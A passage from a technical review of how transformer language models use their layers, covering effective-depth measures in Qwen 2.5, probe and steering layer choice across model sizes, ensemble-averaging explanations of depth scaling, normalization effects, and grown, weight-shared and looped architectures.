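Maps between models suggest that layers at similar relative depth roughly correspond, but they don't show where one kind of processing ends and another begins. Locating that boundary requires a rule that picks out one layer in each model. Hu and colleagues applied three such rules to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each rule gives a model's effective depth, the layer at which the model supposedly stops building new features and starts refining its output. Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays at a roughly constant share of total depth as models grow, but how well this holds depends on the rule.

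### Three measures of effective depth

The first rule uses the cosine between a layer's update and the residual stream. This cosine is mostly negative in the first half of the stack and positive later. Hu and colleagues average the cosines for the whole layer, its attention part and its MLP part, and place the boundary where this average turns from negative to positive.

The other two rules use the logit lens. One places the boundary where the lens's KL divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum for that model. The other places it where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final output's top five by more than 0.3, an average of more than 1.5 shared tokens.

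The table gives the results on HellaSwag for the "instruct" versions, which Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions. Layer numbers start at zero, and the relative depth is in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 21 (0.79) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
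| 14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 40 (0.85) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 60 (0.95) | 61 (0.97) |

The rules give widely different boundaries for the same model. In the 14B version, the cosine turns positive at layer 27, but the top tokens don't reach the required overlap until layer 45, so these can't both be the point where the model stops building features. The cosine rule probably detects a change in how layers write to the stream, while the two lens rules detect when the unembedding matrix can decode the result. The layers in between would then be roughly where Lad and colleagues place prediction ensembling.

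### Constant share or constant count?

The relative depths in the table look fairly steady, but they hide large differences in the number of layers that remain after each boundary.

| Model | Layers | After the cosine boundary | After the KL boundary | After the overlap boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 7B | 28 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 14B | 48 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 32B | 64 | 20 | 3 | 2 |

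By the cosine measure, the part after the boundary gets longer in deeper models and takes up a roughly constant share of the stack, between 31% and 42%. But the 32B model has 16 more layers than the 14B model, and its boundary is exactly 16 layers later, at layer 43, as if all the extra layers had been added before it. A constant share would have put the boundary near layer 36.

Under the KL measure, the final stage looks more like a short ending whose length has no fixed relation to the model's depth. In the two 28-layer models, an average of four layers follow the boundary. The same share of layers would be about seven in the 48-layer 14B model and nine in the 64-layer 32B model. The actual numbers are seven and three, so the 14B model fits a constant share and the 32B model is closer to a constant count. Because the ending is a small part of the model, the ratio of the boundary's position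 to total depth can seem stable, at 0.85 or 0.95, even when the ending's length more than doubles. The claim that this ratio is stable therefore depends on which measure is used.

The four models also have only three distinct depths, too few to distinguish a constant share of depth from many other relationships. Depth can't explain why the KL boundaries of the two 28-layer models are four layers apart, but their different widths or the 1.5B model's shared embedding matrix could.

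The KL rule can also fail outright. For a 1.5B model trained on reasoning, it puts the boundary at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on competition math and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues don't explain the last value, but a single extreme reading could produce it. Suppose the KL divergence is 10 bits in most early layers, so the threshold is 5 bits. If the first layer instead has a divergence of 21 bits, the threshold rises to 10.5, and the next layer, at 10 bits, is already below it.

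Some independent evidence supports a constant share. Gandikota and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in Llama models of different sizes and found that it began to rise at about 40% of depth in all of them, which is around layer 6 in a 16-layer model and layer 13 in a 32-layer one. They also report that models of different sizes develop similar representations at similar relative depths. However, a rise in intrinsic dimension needn't coincide with any of Hu and colleagues' boundaries.

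### Does the boundary move on harder problems?

If a model needed more layers to build features for a difficult problem, effective depth would depend on the text as well as the model. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

    depth score = sum of (l × e_l) / sum of e_l

Here e_l is the average effect that skipping layer l has on later layers at later tokens. If only layers 10, 20 and 30 matter, with importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 100/6, or 16.7. If a harder problem raised the importance of layer 30 to 3, the score would rise to 20.

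The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts needed in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, though 20 examples per level can reveal only a large shift. The score also averages over positions in the answer. The written solution to a hard problem can consist mostly of easy tokens, such as a number repeated from the line above, so the average could hide a few tokens that need many more layers.

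Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is largely the same on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of high-school competition problems from 2024. But in all four instruct models, the cosine boundary is three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. In the 1.5B model, the boundary is at a relative depth of 0.61 on HellaSwag and 0.75 on GSM8K, a larger gap than between any two model sizes on HellaSwag.

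Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because AIME24 is much harder than GSM8K, yet the boundary is earlier on AIME24 in all four models. Something else about the texts may matter, such as how many numbers they contain. The KL boundary doesn't clarify the cause, since on the math problems it is slightly later in two of the models, unchanged in one and slightly earlier in the other.

Curth and colleagues partly disagree, because several larger models in their family-story experiment reached answers earlier on the easier stories. They suggest that Hu and colleagues missed this effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged their measures over many tokens. The objection is reasonable, but the two studies also measure different things. The correct answer can become readable at a later layer on harder stories even if the layer where updates start strengthening the stream doesn't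 change.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* how much averaging can hide. For each token a model generated, they found the first layer whose logit-lens prediction was within a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) of 0.5 from the final layer's. They then counted the tokens that first met this threshold in the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in OpenAI's 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B.

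In one example, words such as "and" and "is" settled in relatively shallow layers, while tokens after an equals sign and the answer, "13", settled in much deeper ones. The answer then settled in gradually shallower layers each time the model repeated it. A single boundary for a text is therefore an average over tokens that settle at very different depths, and it will shift if the mix of tokens changes.

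Chen and colleagues also found that answers with more late-settling tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two of them. However, they sorted the answers into five groups and compared the groups' average accuracy, so each correlation uses only five points. The result also doesn't show that harder problems use more layers. Accuracy is usually higher on easier questions, so if the groups mix questions of different difficulty, the correlation could even mean that easy questions have more late-settling tokens.

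### Reasoning training and fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested whether models trained to write out long chains of reasoning solve harder problems because they use more of their layers for each token. They took four Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek had further trained on reasoning written by its R1 model, and compared each with the model it started from on all three sets of problems. The cosine boundary moved by at most one layer in ten of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, both on GSM8K, it moved five layers later in the 7B model and four layers earlier in the 32B model. These figures fit Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement comes from reasoning over longer texts and not from deeper processing of each token.

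Other differences in training seem to matter more. Alibaba made a general instruct version and a mathematics version of Qwen 2.5 7B, both with the same architecture. On GSM8K, the cosine boundary is at layer 20 in the instruct version and layer 11 in the math version, a gap of about a third of the stack. On HellaSwag, the boundaries are only one layer apart, so the GSM8K gap could be a quirk of the measure, but it could also mean that specialized training moves the boundary on texts from the specialty.

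Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence that training can move a boundary. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories using two methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additions to the existing weights, here only in the attention parts, while full fine-tuning changes every weight.

After LoRA training, family words became readable at about the same depth as before, and models didn't need more layers to answer harder stories. After full fine-tuning, family words became readable at much earlier layers, particularly in the larger models, and correct answers to harder stories emerged at later layers than answers to easier ones. These models had lost their general language ability, though, and did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which has to handle ordinary language must reserve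 some layers for tasks such as detokenization.

Csordás and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. The model at first seemed, by their measures, to use more of its layers, but when they examined individual problems, the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the prediction. The number of layers is constant in all of these experiments, so any rule that predicts a boundary from depth alone will work only for models with similar training.

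### Testing whether a frame is scale-stable

To show that stages are a reliable guide to larger models, researchers would first have to fix the measure, the text and the threshold, and locate the boundary in small models. They would then have to state which quantity stays constant as models grow, such as the fraction of layers before the boundary or the number of layers after it, and use it to predict the boundary in a larger model before measuring it.

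The prediction should also help in choosing a layer, which people commonly do to train a probe on its states or to steer the model's behavior by adding a vector to the residual stream. A layer chosen from the theory should work better than one chosen by a simple rule such as "use the middle layer". If every layer in the upper half works about equally well, even a precise prediction adds little.

None of the studies below runs the full test, but several run parts of it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on every layer of seven Qwen 2.5 models to judge whether statements are true. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of depth. It was layer 16 of 24 in the 0.5B model, 18 of 28 in the 1.5B, 27 of 36 in the 3B and 19 of 28 in the 7B. Across these four models, the best layer is on average at 68% of depth and nine layers from the output. The table uses these averages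 to predict the best layer in the three larger models.

| Model | Layers | Actual best layer | Same relative depth | Same count from output | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 33 | 39 | 24 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 55 | 32 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 55 | 71 | 40 |

Relative depth predicts the best layer to within two layers for the 14B and 32B models. It misses by nine layers for the 72B model, where counting from the output is slightly closer. For all three models, it is closer than choosing the middle layer. This is the best evidence here that a position found in small models can carry over to larger ones, though it covers only one model family and one task. Choosing the right layer also matters less as models grow. Using the best layer instead of the last one lowered the probe's error by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest.

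In the results of *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), by contrast, distance from the output predicts the best layer to probe better than relative depth does. *PEP* used probes to detect hallucinations (made-up or false answers) in Qwen 3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers. At one token position, the median best layers were 19, 25 and 53. The first two have an average relative depth of 0.69, which predicts layer 44 for the largest model. They are also an average of ten layers from the output, which predicts layer 54, one layer too deep. At a second position, the largest model's best layer was 57, and counting from the output was again much closer.

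The two studies differ in task and model generation, and either difference could explain why they favor different rules. The best layer also varied with the questions. In *Prompt Embedding Probes*, its median relative depth at the first position was 0.58 on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and 0.83 on MedQA, a medical one. This difference is larger than the one between model sizes.

In other cases, neither rule works. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. In Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probes did best at a relative depth of 0.96 to 0.97. In the 14B and 32B models, they did best at 0.02 to 0.03, within the first few layers. The model has combined little context by that depth, so the probes may have relied on differences in wording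 between the two kinds of prompt. If so, the result is weak evidence of where larger models recognize a test. But it shows that the best layer for a probe can move from near the last layer to near the first within a single model family.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similarly irregular pattern for hallucination probes. The best layer to probe was at 9% of depth in the smallest GPT-2 and 59% in the largest. In Pythia, it was at 47% in the 1.4B model but 25% in the 6.9B model. The 410M model has as many layers as the 1.4B model, but probing it worked best at the embedding, before any layer had run. The researchers warn that this last result may come from an error in how they extracted the hidden states.

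### Comparing with the middle-layer rule

These results locate the best layer but don't show how much worse the others are. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the researchers read and steered every model at a relative depth of about 0.44. To check this choice, they trained probes at other depths in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. From three-eighths of the way up onward, the AUROC for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04. Using a theory of stages to choose a layer could therefore improve very little on using the middle layer in these models.

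*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers trained probes for five safety-related concepts on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and transferred them to the 48-layer 14B model without labeled examples from it. They tested every pairing of four layers from each model, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of depth. Probes from all four source layers transferred best to the middle layer of the 14B model. The average AUROC was 0.91 with that layer and 0.89 with layers matched by relative depth. If layers at the same relative depth did the same work, each probe should have transferred best to the layer at its own relative depth.

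With Mistral 7B as the target, matching layers by relative depth did slightly better than using the middle layer (0.82 against 0.80). The differences are small in both cases, so for this practical purpose, matching by relative depth has no clear advantage over using the middle layer, which requires no theory. Layers at the same relative depth could still do similar work if the middle layers make all five concepts easier to read.

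The best layer for steering can differ from the best layer for probing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three models that process several kinds of input, such as text and sound. Steering worked best at a relative depth of 0.48 to 0.74, while the best probing layers ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. The researchers present the steering range as a stable zone, but with only three models, it may just be the spread of the values they observed. The range is also wide, and would cover about 17 layers in a 64-layer model.

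*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes choosing the steering layer by logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens already gives the correct next token. Billa tested this on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B with five kinds of prompt, such as sums and sequences of months. To steer toward an answer such as "9", he took the average state on prompts with that answer, subtracted the average state on the other prompts, and added the difference to the residual stream. For four of the five kinds, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy had at least 99.7% of the effect of steering at the best layer. Steering at the middle layer was far less effective.

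This clearly beats the middle-layer rule, but always choosing the second-to-last layer would have done nearly as well. That layer, layer 24, was either the best or next to the best for the same four kinds of prompt. For two of the four, Billa also computed the direction from only three or four prompts with the target answer. The best layer also depends on what one wants to change. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering whether the model refuses a request worked at the middle layer.

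Billa found that lens accuracy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B predicted how strongly different concepts could be steered in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. A researcher can therefore use the small model to choose which concepts to try in the larger one, but not which layer to steer. To choose the layer, Billa applies the lens to the larger model itself, which adds only about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts.

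## Why added layers make smaller changes, and which designs alter the pattern

Relative depth predicts the best layer to probe in some larger models but not in others. Knowing what the extra layers of a deeper model contribute would help us tell these cases apart. Liu and colleagues argue that most layers make rough estimates of the same result, and that a deeper model does better mainly because it averages more of them. If so, the middle of a deeper model would gain layers only because averaging more estimates reduces error. But the pattern may also depend on how engineers build and train current models, and a few recent designs depart from it.

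### Three ways to use depth

Liu and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which they call compositional assembly, procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. Under compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layers below it. Easy tokens should need few layers, so their states should stop changing earlier than those of harder tokens.

Under procedural assembly, the state follows a smooth path from the embedding to the final layer. Each layer approximates a short piece of that path with a straight step, as a computer simulation does with a planet's orbit. In a deeper model, the steps are shorter and follow the curve more closely.

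Under ensemble averaging, each layer or small group of layers computes an imperfect estimate of the whole transformation and adds a small share of it to the residual stream. More layers help because their errors differ and partly cancel.

Iterative refinement is compatible with both procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. Both can also explain why swapping neighboring middle layers does only mild damage. In ensemble averaging, the order of the terms doesn't matter. In procedural assembly, neighboring steps on a smooth path would be nearly identical, so they could be swapped too.

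### How far each layer turns the state

To see which regime fits, Liu and colleagues ran models on about 2 million tokens of web text and measured the angle between each token's state before and after every layer. The angle doesn't depend on the state's length, which normalization removes anyway.

In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn the average state by close to 90 degrees. The middle layers each turn it by a similar, much smaller angle. The researchers treated each token's 24 angles as one data point, and the points formed two clusters when plotted along their two main directions of variation. One cluster, with about 99.6% of the tokens, lay near an idealized token whose state turns by 26 degrees in every middle layer. The other lay near an idealized token whose state turns for six middle layers and then stops. The tokens they checked in this small cluster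 were the first tokens of documents, which have no earlier text to draw on. So even this early stopping doesn't seem to mean that the model had finished with an easy word.

This is good evidence against a strict hierarchy in which easy tokens finish early. But the angle measures only how far a layer turns the state, so two layers that each turn it by 26 degrees could compute entirely different things. A state can also keep turning after the prediction we read from it has settled, so the result doesn't conflict with the lens studies, where predictions for different tokens settled at very different depths.

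The first and last layers turn the state by similarly large angles in Pythia models of every depth, while the average angle in the middle layers falls roughly as 1/depth. If that average is 26 degrees in a 24-layer model, it would be about 17 degrees in the 36-layer Pythia 12B. Qwen 2.5 models behave much the same way. In Meta's OPT models, the last layer doesn't turn the state by a large angle on average, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the last few layers perform a fixed operation together.

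By this measure, only one layer at each end keeps a constant role in Pythia. That is far fewer than the several layers over which Llama 2 7B seems to assemble words, perhaps because word assembly affects only a small part of each update. Width also rises with depth in most of these models, but comparing Pythia 410M with the wider, equally deep 1.4B model would show whether depth alone sets the angle.

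Shrinking angles are consistent with both procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. The directions of successive updates should help separate them, because successive short steps along a smooth path point in almost the same direction. In Pythia, neighboring updates are only weakly correlated. A smooth path seems even less likely in the model families where adjacent layers partly undo each other.

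### Why averaging gives a loss of 1/depth

Suppose that the ideal total change to the state is a vector F, and that each of ℓ layers estimates F with an error e. If each layer adds its estimate divided by ℓ, the total change is

    (1/ℓ) × [(F + e_1) + ... + (F + e_ℓ)]  =  F + (e_1 + ... + e_ℓ) / ℓ

If the errors are independent and average zero, their squared lengths add. With s² as the average squared length of one error, the remaining error has

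    expected squared length  =  ℓ × s² / ℓ²  =  s² / ℓ

The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error. The excess loss should therefore fall as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the depth, so doubling the depth should halve it.

This also explains how layers with the same target can write in nearly perpendicular directions. If F has length 1 and each error has length 5, any two updates have an average cosine of only about 1/26, or 0.04, because the errors dominate them. The remaining error has a length of about 1.02 with 24 layers and 0.51 with 96, so its square falls to a quarter.

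The argument still holds if errors are somewhat dependent. If neighboring errors had a correlation of −0.2 and non-neighboring errors were independent, the squared error would be about 40% smaller at every depth, but it would still fall as 1/ℓ. An error shared by all layers is a bigger problem, since averaging can't remove it.

If the path is instead smooth, a straight step of length 1/ℓ misses the curve by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ², and the excess loss depends on how these errors combine. If training hasn't matched each layer closely to its piece of the path, that mismatch adds more error than the straight steps do.

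| Source of the error | Error from one layer | Error in the final state | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates, averaged | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ |
| Smooth path, imperfectly trained layers | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ |
| Smooth path, well-trained layers, independent misses | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ^1.5 | 1/ℓ³ |
| Smooth path, well-trained layers, misses in one direction | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ² |

### The depth exponent in Chinchilla's training runs

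Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent by fitting their formula, which has separate terms for width, depth and data, to 203 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The depth term of the loss was inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, and the formula's average error was 0.4%. When they excluded the first and last layers from the depth count, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

Taken at face value, this makes an exponent of 3 very unlikely and counts fairly strongly against 2. Going from 28 to 48 layers would cut the depth term by about 42% if the exponent is 1, but by about 80% if it is 3.

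The standard error probably understates the uncertainty in this estimate. The formula assumes a power law in depth, but some theories predict an exponential decline. Chinchilla's deeper models are also wider (depth grows roughly as width to the power 0.67), so it is hard to tell whether depth or width caused an improvement. The researchers dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, and chose that number partly by looking at the standard error of the depth exponent. Dropping more points gave similar exponents. They also refitted the formula to 200 random resamplings of the data and got an average depth exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with a best fit of 1.2 and a standard error of 0.3. The wider range is safer to use.

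If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, the best use of a parameter budget is to increase width and depth in proportion, and the loss from limited model size should fall as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of 1/3. The original Chinchilla analysis found an exponent of 0.34. This close match is not independent confirmation, because both figures come from the same training runs.

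### Toy networks with a known target

Nobody knows the ideal F for a language model, so Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a known function. That function was a "teacher" network with 128 layers, random weights and no attention, which turned 32 random numbers into probabilities for 128 outputs. "Student" networks of the same width, with 6 to 48 layers and also no attention, learned to reproduce those probabilities.

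In some teachers, all layers had the same weights, so the state followed a smooth path. In others, each layer had its own random weights, so the state took a random walk, which a shallower student can't follow step by step. The random-walk teachers gave depth exponents close to 1 in every condition. With the smooth teachers, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 late in training, as predicted in the table for well-trained layers with independent misses.

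However, the exponent with smooth teachers stayed near 1 when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked. The students were still improving when training stopped, and the researchers attribute the low exponent to incomplete training. They set this case aside for language models because they want to explain the loss after training has converged. This argument is weak because real text often has one very likely next token, so its targets are similarly peaked, and the data term in the Chinchilla fit implies that more training would have lowered the loss further. An exponent near 1 could therefore come from averaging or from a smooth path that the layers have learned imperfectly.

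The weak correlation between neighboring updates isn't conclusive either. Even in students of smooth teachers, the angles between neighboring updates were far from zero, though the updates were more similar than in students of random-walk teachers.

Another toy experiment separates the regimes better. Liu and colleagues gave each student block two MLPs, one to estimate the state half a step ahead and another to use that estimate to compute the full step. Engineers use the same method to simulate smooth motion more accurately. With smooth teachers, the depth exponent rose to about 4, although theory predicts 5. With random-walk teachers it stayed near 1, because the more accurate method helps only when there is a smooth path to follow. Training language models of several depths with blocks like these would be a more direct test than any measurement of existing models.

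For now, averaging seems the slightly more likely explanation of the middle layers. It is compatible with an earlier result in Llama 2 7B, where replacing all the middle layers with copies of the center layer did more damage than skipping them. Even if the middle layers all estimate the same thing, we would expect copies to do damage because they make the same errors, which add up instead of canceling.

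### Groups of layers that grow together

Liu and colleagues accept that layers may form groups with different functions, and that averaging may take place within each group rather than across the whole stack. A deeper model would then have larger groups, so its stages could lengthen in proportion to depth while most single layers remain replaceable.

In one illustration, researchers used causal tracing on the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added noise to the landmark's name, then checked which internal states, when restored, made "Seattle" likely again. They tried six Pythia models, but the five smaller ones gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise. In the 36-layer Pythia 12B, "Seattle" became more likely when they restored a state at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers, or the state at "downtown" in a later group.

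They then compared this with published results for models with 28, 44 and 48 layers and found that the span of each group grew roughly in proportion to depth. This supports proportional stretching, but the comparison was visual and across model families, and their own data came from one sentence with one sample of noise.

### How pre-norm weakens the link between late layers

Csordás and colleagues point out that at the start of training, every attention and MLP sublayer in a pre-norm model adds an output of about the same expected length to the residual stream. The stream grows as these outputs accumulate, so later outputs change its direction less.

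Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth makes many late layers ineffective. (Wenfang Sun led this work, and Qi Sun led the layer-skipping study *Transformer Layers as Painters*.) Their argument concerns how the output of a part responds to a small change in its input x:

    output      =  x + f(Norm(x))
    derivative  =  I + f'(Norm(x)) × Norm'(x)

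Here f is the attention or MLP function. The identity matrix I passes a change in x straight through, and the other term is f's response to that change. Normalization divides by the size of x, so Norm'(x) shrinks as the stream grows. In a late layer the derivative approaches I, so the layer's update hardly depends on small changes made by earlier layers.

How fast this happens depends on how fast the stream's variance grows. Under simplifying assumptions, such as independent, normally distributed states and weights, Sun and colleagues derive that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. At the exponential limit, the derivative of the whole stack stays below a constant however many layers it has, so very late layers must act almost like the identity. Exponential growth is only the upper limit in their derivation, although their abstract describes the growth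 as exponential.

Sun and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and found that many of the later ones made little difference to MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after each addition (post-norm), the late layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so a more informative comparison is between two 130-million-parameter Llama models they trained, which differed only in where they normalized. In the post-norm model, the early layers changed the state little and were easy to remove. In the pre-norm model, the late layers had the most similar states, and most layers after the first were easy to remove.

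This is good evidence that the placement of normalization affects which layers matter, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that late layers are useless. A layer that adds the same large vector to every state has a derivative of exactly the identity matrix, yet it can change the prediction a lot. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a late layer changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. That experiment also found that late layers hardly depend on one another, which the growth of the residual stream would better explain.

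Large pre-norm models don't all show the same pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen 3 32B, seems to use all its layers, and that its late layers change the residual stream more than its early ones.

### Scaling down the normalized input

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each normalization step by 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer's number. The factor is 0.5 in layer 4 and 0.2 in layer 25. This slows the growth of the stream and lowers the upper limit on its variance from exponential to less than quadratic growth with depth. The method adds no parameters and needs no tuning. The researchers report lower loss than with earlier normalization methods in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the benefit carried over to fine-tuning. However, every model in their scaling comparison trained on only 20 billion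 tokens, which is very little for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Scaling won't necessarily make late layers count for more, because it also shrinks their updates. Suppose a stream starts with length 1 and receives perpendicular updates. If every update has length 1, the update at layer 25 is 0.20 times as long as the stream. If the updates instead shrink as 1/√ℓ, the stream is shorter, but the ratio at layer 25 is only about 0.09. Training could enlarge the late layers' weights to compensate, so experiments are needed to determine whether scaling works as intended.

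Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, with and without the scaling. In the smaller model, scaling lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.18 to 2.16. In the larger one, the loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without. At both sizes, the scaled model seemed to use its late layers less, because its predictions resembled the final ones at an earlier layer. At 1.7 billion parameters, it also had a lower depth score, which measures how much late layers affect later tokens. The scaling may still help training in some settings, but probably not by making the model use its late layers more.

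### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues mainly study a different way to change how models use depth. In MIDAS, a method from earlier work, training begins with a shallow model, here one block of four layers. At intervals, the experimenter copies the block at or just before the middle of the stack and inserts the copy next to the original. The two blocks start out identical and diverge as training continues. Kapl and colleagues also introduce LIDAS, a variant that copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if they belong to two different blocks.

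The finished 1.7-billion-parameter models have 24 layers and the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start, so any difference in how they use depth must come from training. The table gives loss on held-out text and percentage scores on math word problems and "reasoning primitives", which are small synthetic tasks such as keeping track of assigned variables.

| 1.7B model | Loss | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
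|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

The grown models match the ordinary model's loss and do better on both kinds of reasoning task, with about 23% less training compute. Their late layers also contribute more to the prediction. On one primitive, the ordinary model's predictions, read with a tuned lens, reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while those of the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

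There is stronger evidence that grown models use their depth differently than that they benefit from doing so. Kapl and colleagues link the grown models' better reasoning to their better use of depth, but in their own table LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on primitives by almost ten points, more than MIDAS did, while lowering the depth score. After further training on mathematical text, the grown 1.7B models' lead on word problems also shrank to about one point, although the 360M models' lead grew.

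The order of the work changed most. Swapping two neighboring blocks of four layers did a lot of damage to the ordinary model but fairly little to the grown models. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers damaged a grown model much more, particularly when the four straddled a boundary between blocks. Each middle block of a grown model seems to repeat the same cycle. The attention output is weakest in the block's first layer and strongest in its last, and the third layer draws on the output of almost all the layers before it.

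A layer's position in its block therefore predicts its role in such a model better than its relative depth does. Layers 11 and 15 of the 24, each the third in its block, are more alike than layers 11 and 12. A map of the stages in an ordinary 24-layer model would miss this pattern if applied to a grown one, even though the two have identical architectures.

### Sharing weights between layers

Universal Transformers enforce this repetition by applying the same weights at every step. Csordás and colleagues tested one such design, MoEUT, which selects different parts of its shared weights for different tokens. They expected sharing to help because a skill an early layer learns is then available at every later step. They trained a MoEUT model and a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic problems. They also trained versions of both to predict only the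 answers, not the questions.

Researchers tested how long a model needed each token by replacing the token's state at one layer with an average state and checking whether the answer changed. MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard model, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. The standard model also used more layers with answer-only training, perhaps because questions are mostly unpredictable and modeling them takes up capacity.

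All the models trained from scratch, including the standard ones, used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear change of this kind after fine-tuning on the same type of problem. Stacked layers can therefore learn to work in sequence, and training on general text may partly explain why large models seem not to do so. The evidence is thin, since the researchers examined only four examples by eye. Using more depth also didn't guarantee better answers. On a set of longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT scored 36% against the standard model's 41% when training included the questions, and 63% against 48% when it didn't.

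### Stages that repeat in every loop

Looped language models apply the same group of layers several times, and some have ordinary layers before and after the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models with standard models. It measured how widely each layer spreads its attention using a mixing score, which is the entropy of a token's attention weights divided by the largest entropy possible at that position. A token that attends equally to 4 of 16 available positions scores log 4 / log 16, or 0.5.

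In looped models, each loop repeated the stages of an ordinary stack. If stages depended only on position in the full sequence of computation, they would have stretched over all the loops, with early-stage behavior in the first loop and late-stage behavior in the last. Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch, had a mixing profile within each loop that resembled that of an entire Llama model. Parcae, another looped model, resembled a version of itself trained to run the loop only once. In a Llama model converted to a looped design, the layers outside the loop handled the beginning and end stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones.

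Probes and the logit lens gave broadly similar results. On a set of school science questions, probe accuracy tended to peak in the middle of the loop, while lens accuracy rose toward its end. Ouro has no separate layers after the loop, so every pass ends with a state that is close to a prediction. In later loops, the first few layers moved the state further from a prediction, and lens accuracy fell before rising again.

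The exception is Huginn, whose attention pattern did not resemble that of any standard model the researchers knew of. They think this is because Huginn normalizes the residual stream itself in every layer, which prevents the very large activations that seem to produce the usual stages. When they removed the MLP that creates those activations in a standard model, the model's stages changed too. Normalization may therefore affect which stages appear, as well as how much the late layers matter.

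Growth of the residual stream is a problem in looped models because the same weights must handle a longer stream on every pass. Many looped models avoid this by shrinking the stream from the previous pass and feeding the original input back in. If each pass multiplies the stream by 0.5 and adds a perpendicular update of length 1, the stream's length levels off at about 1.15. If the factor is 1, as in an ordinary stack, the length reaches about 10 after 100 passes.

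Blayney and colleagues tested this factor in small Parcae models trained with up to 16 loops. With a factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops, and the prediction error held steady. With a factor of 1, the stream kept growing, the stages drifted and the error rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. Ouro, which doesn't feed its input back in, also drifted beyond its trained number of loops. Extra steps preserve a model's stages only if its layers keep receiving the kind of state they learned to process.

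### What separate layers add

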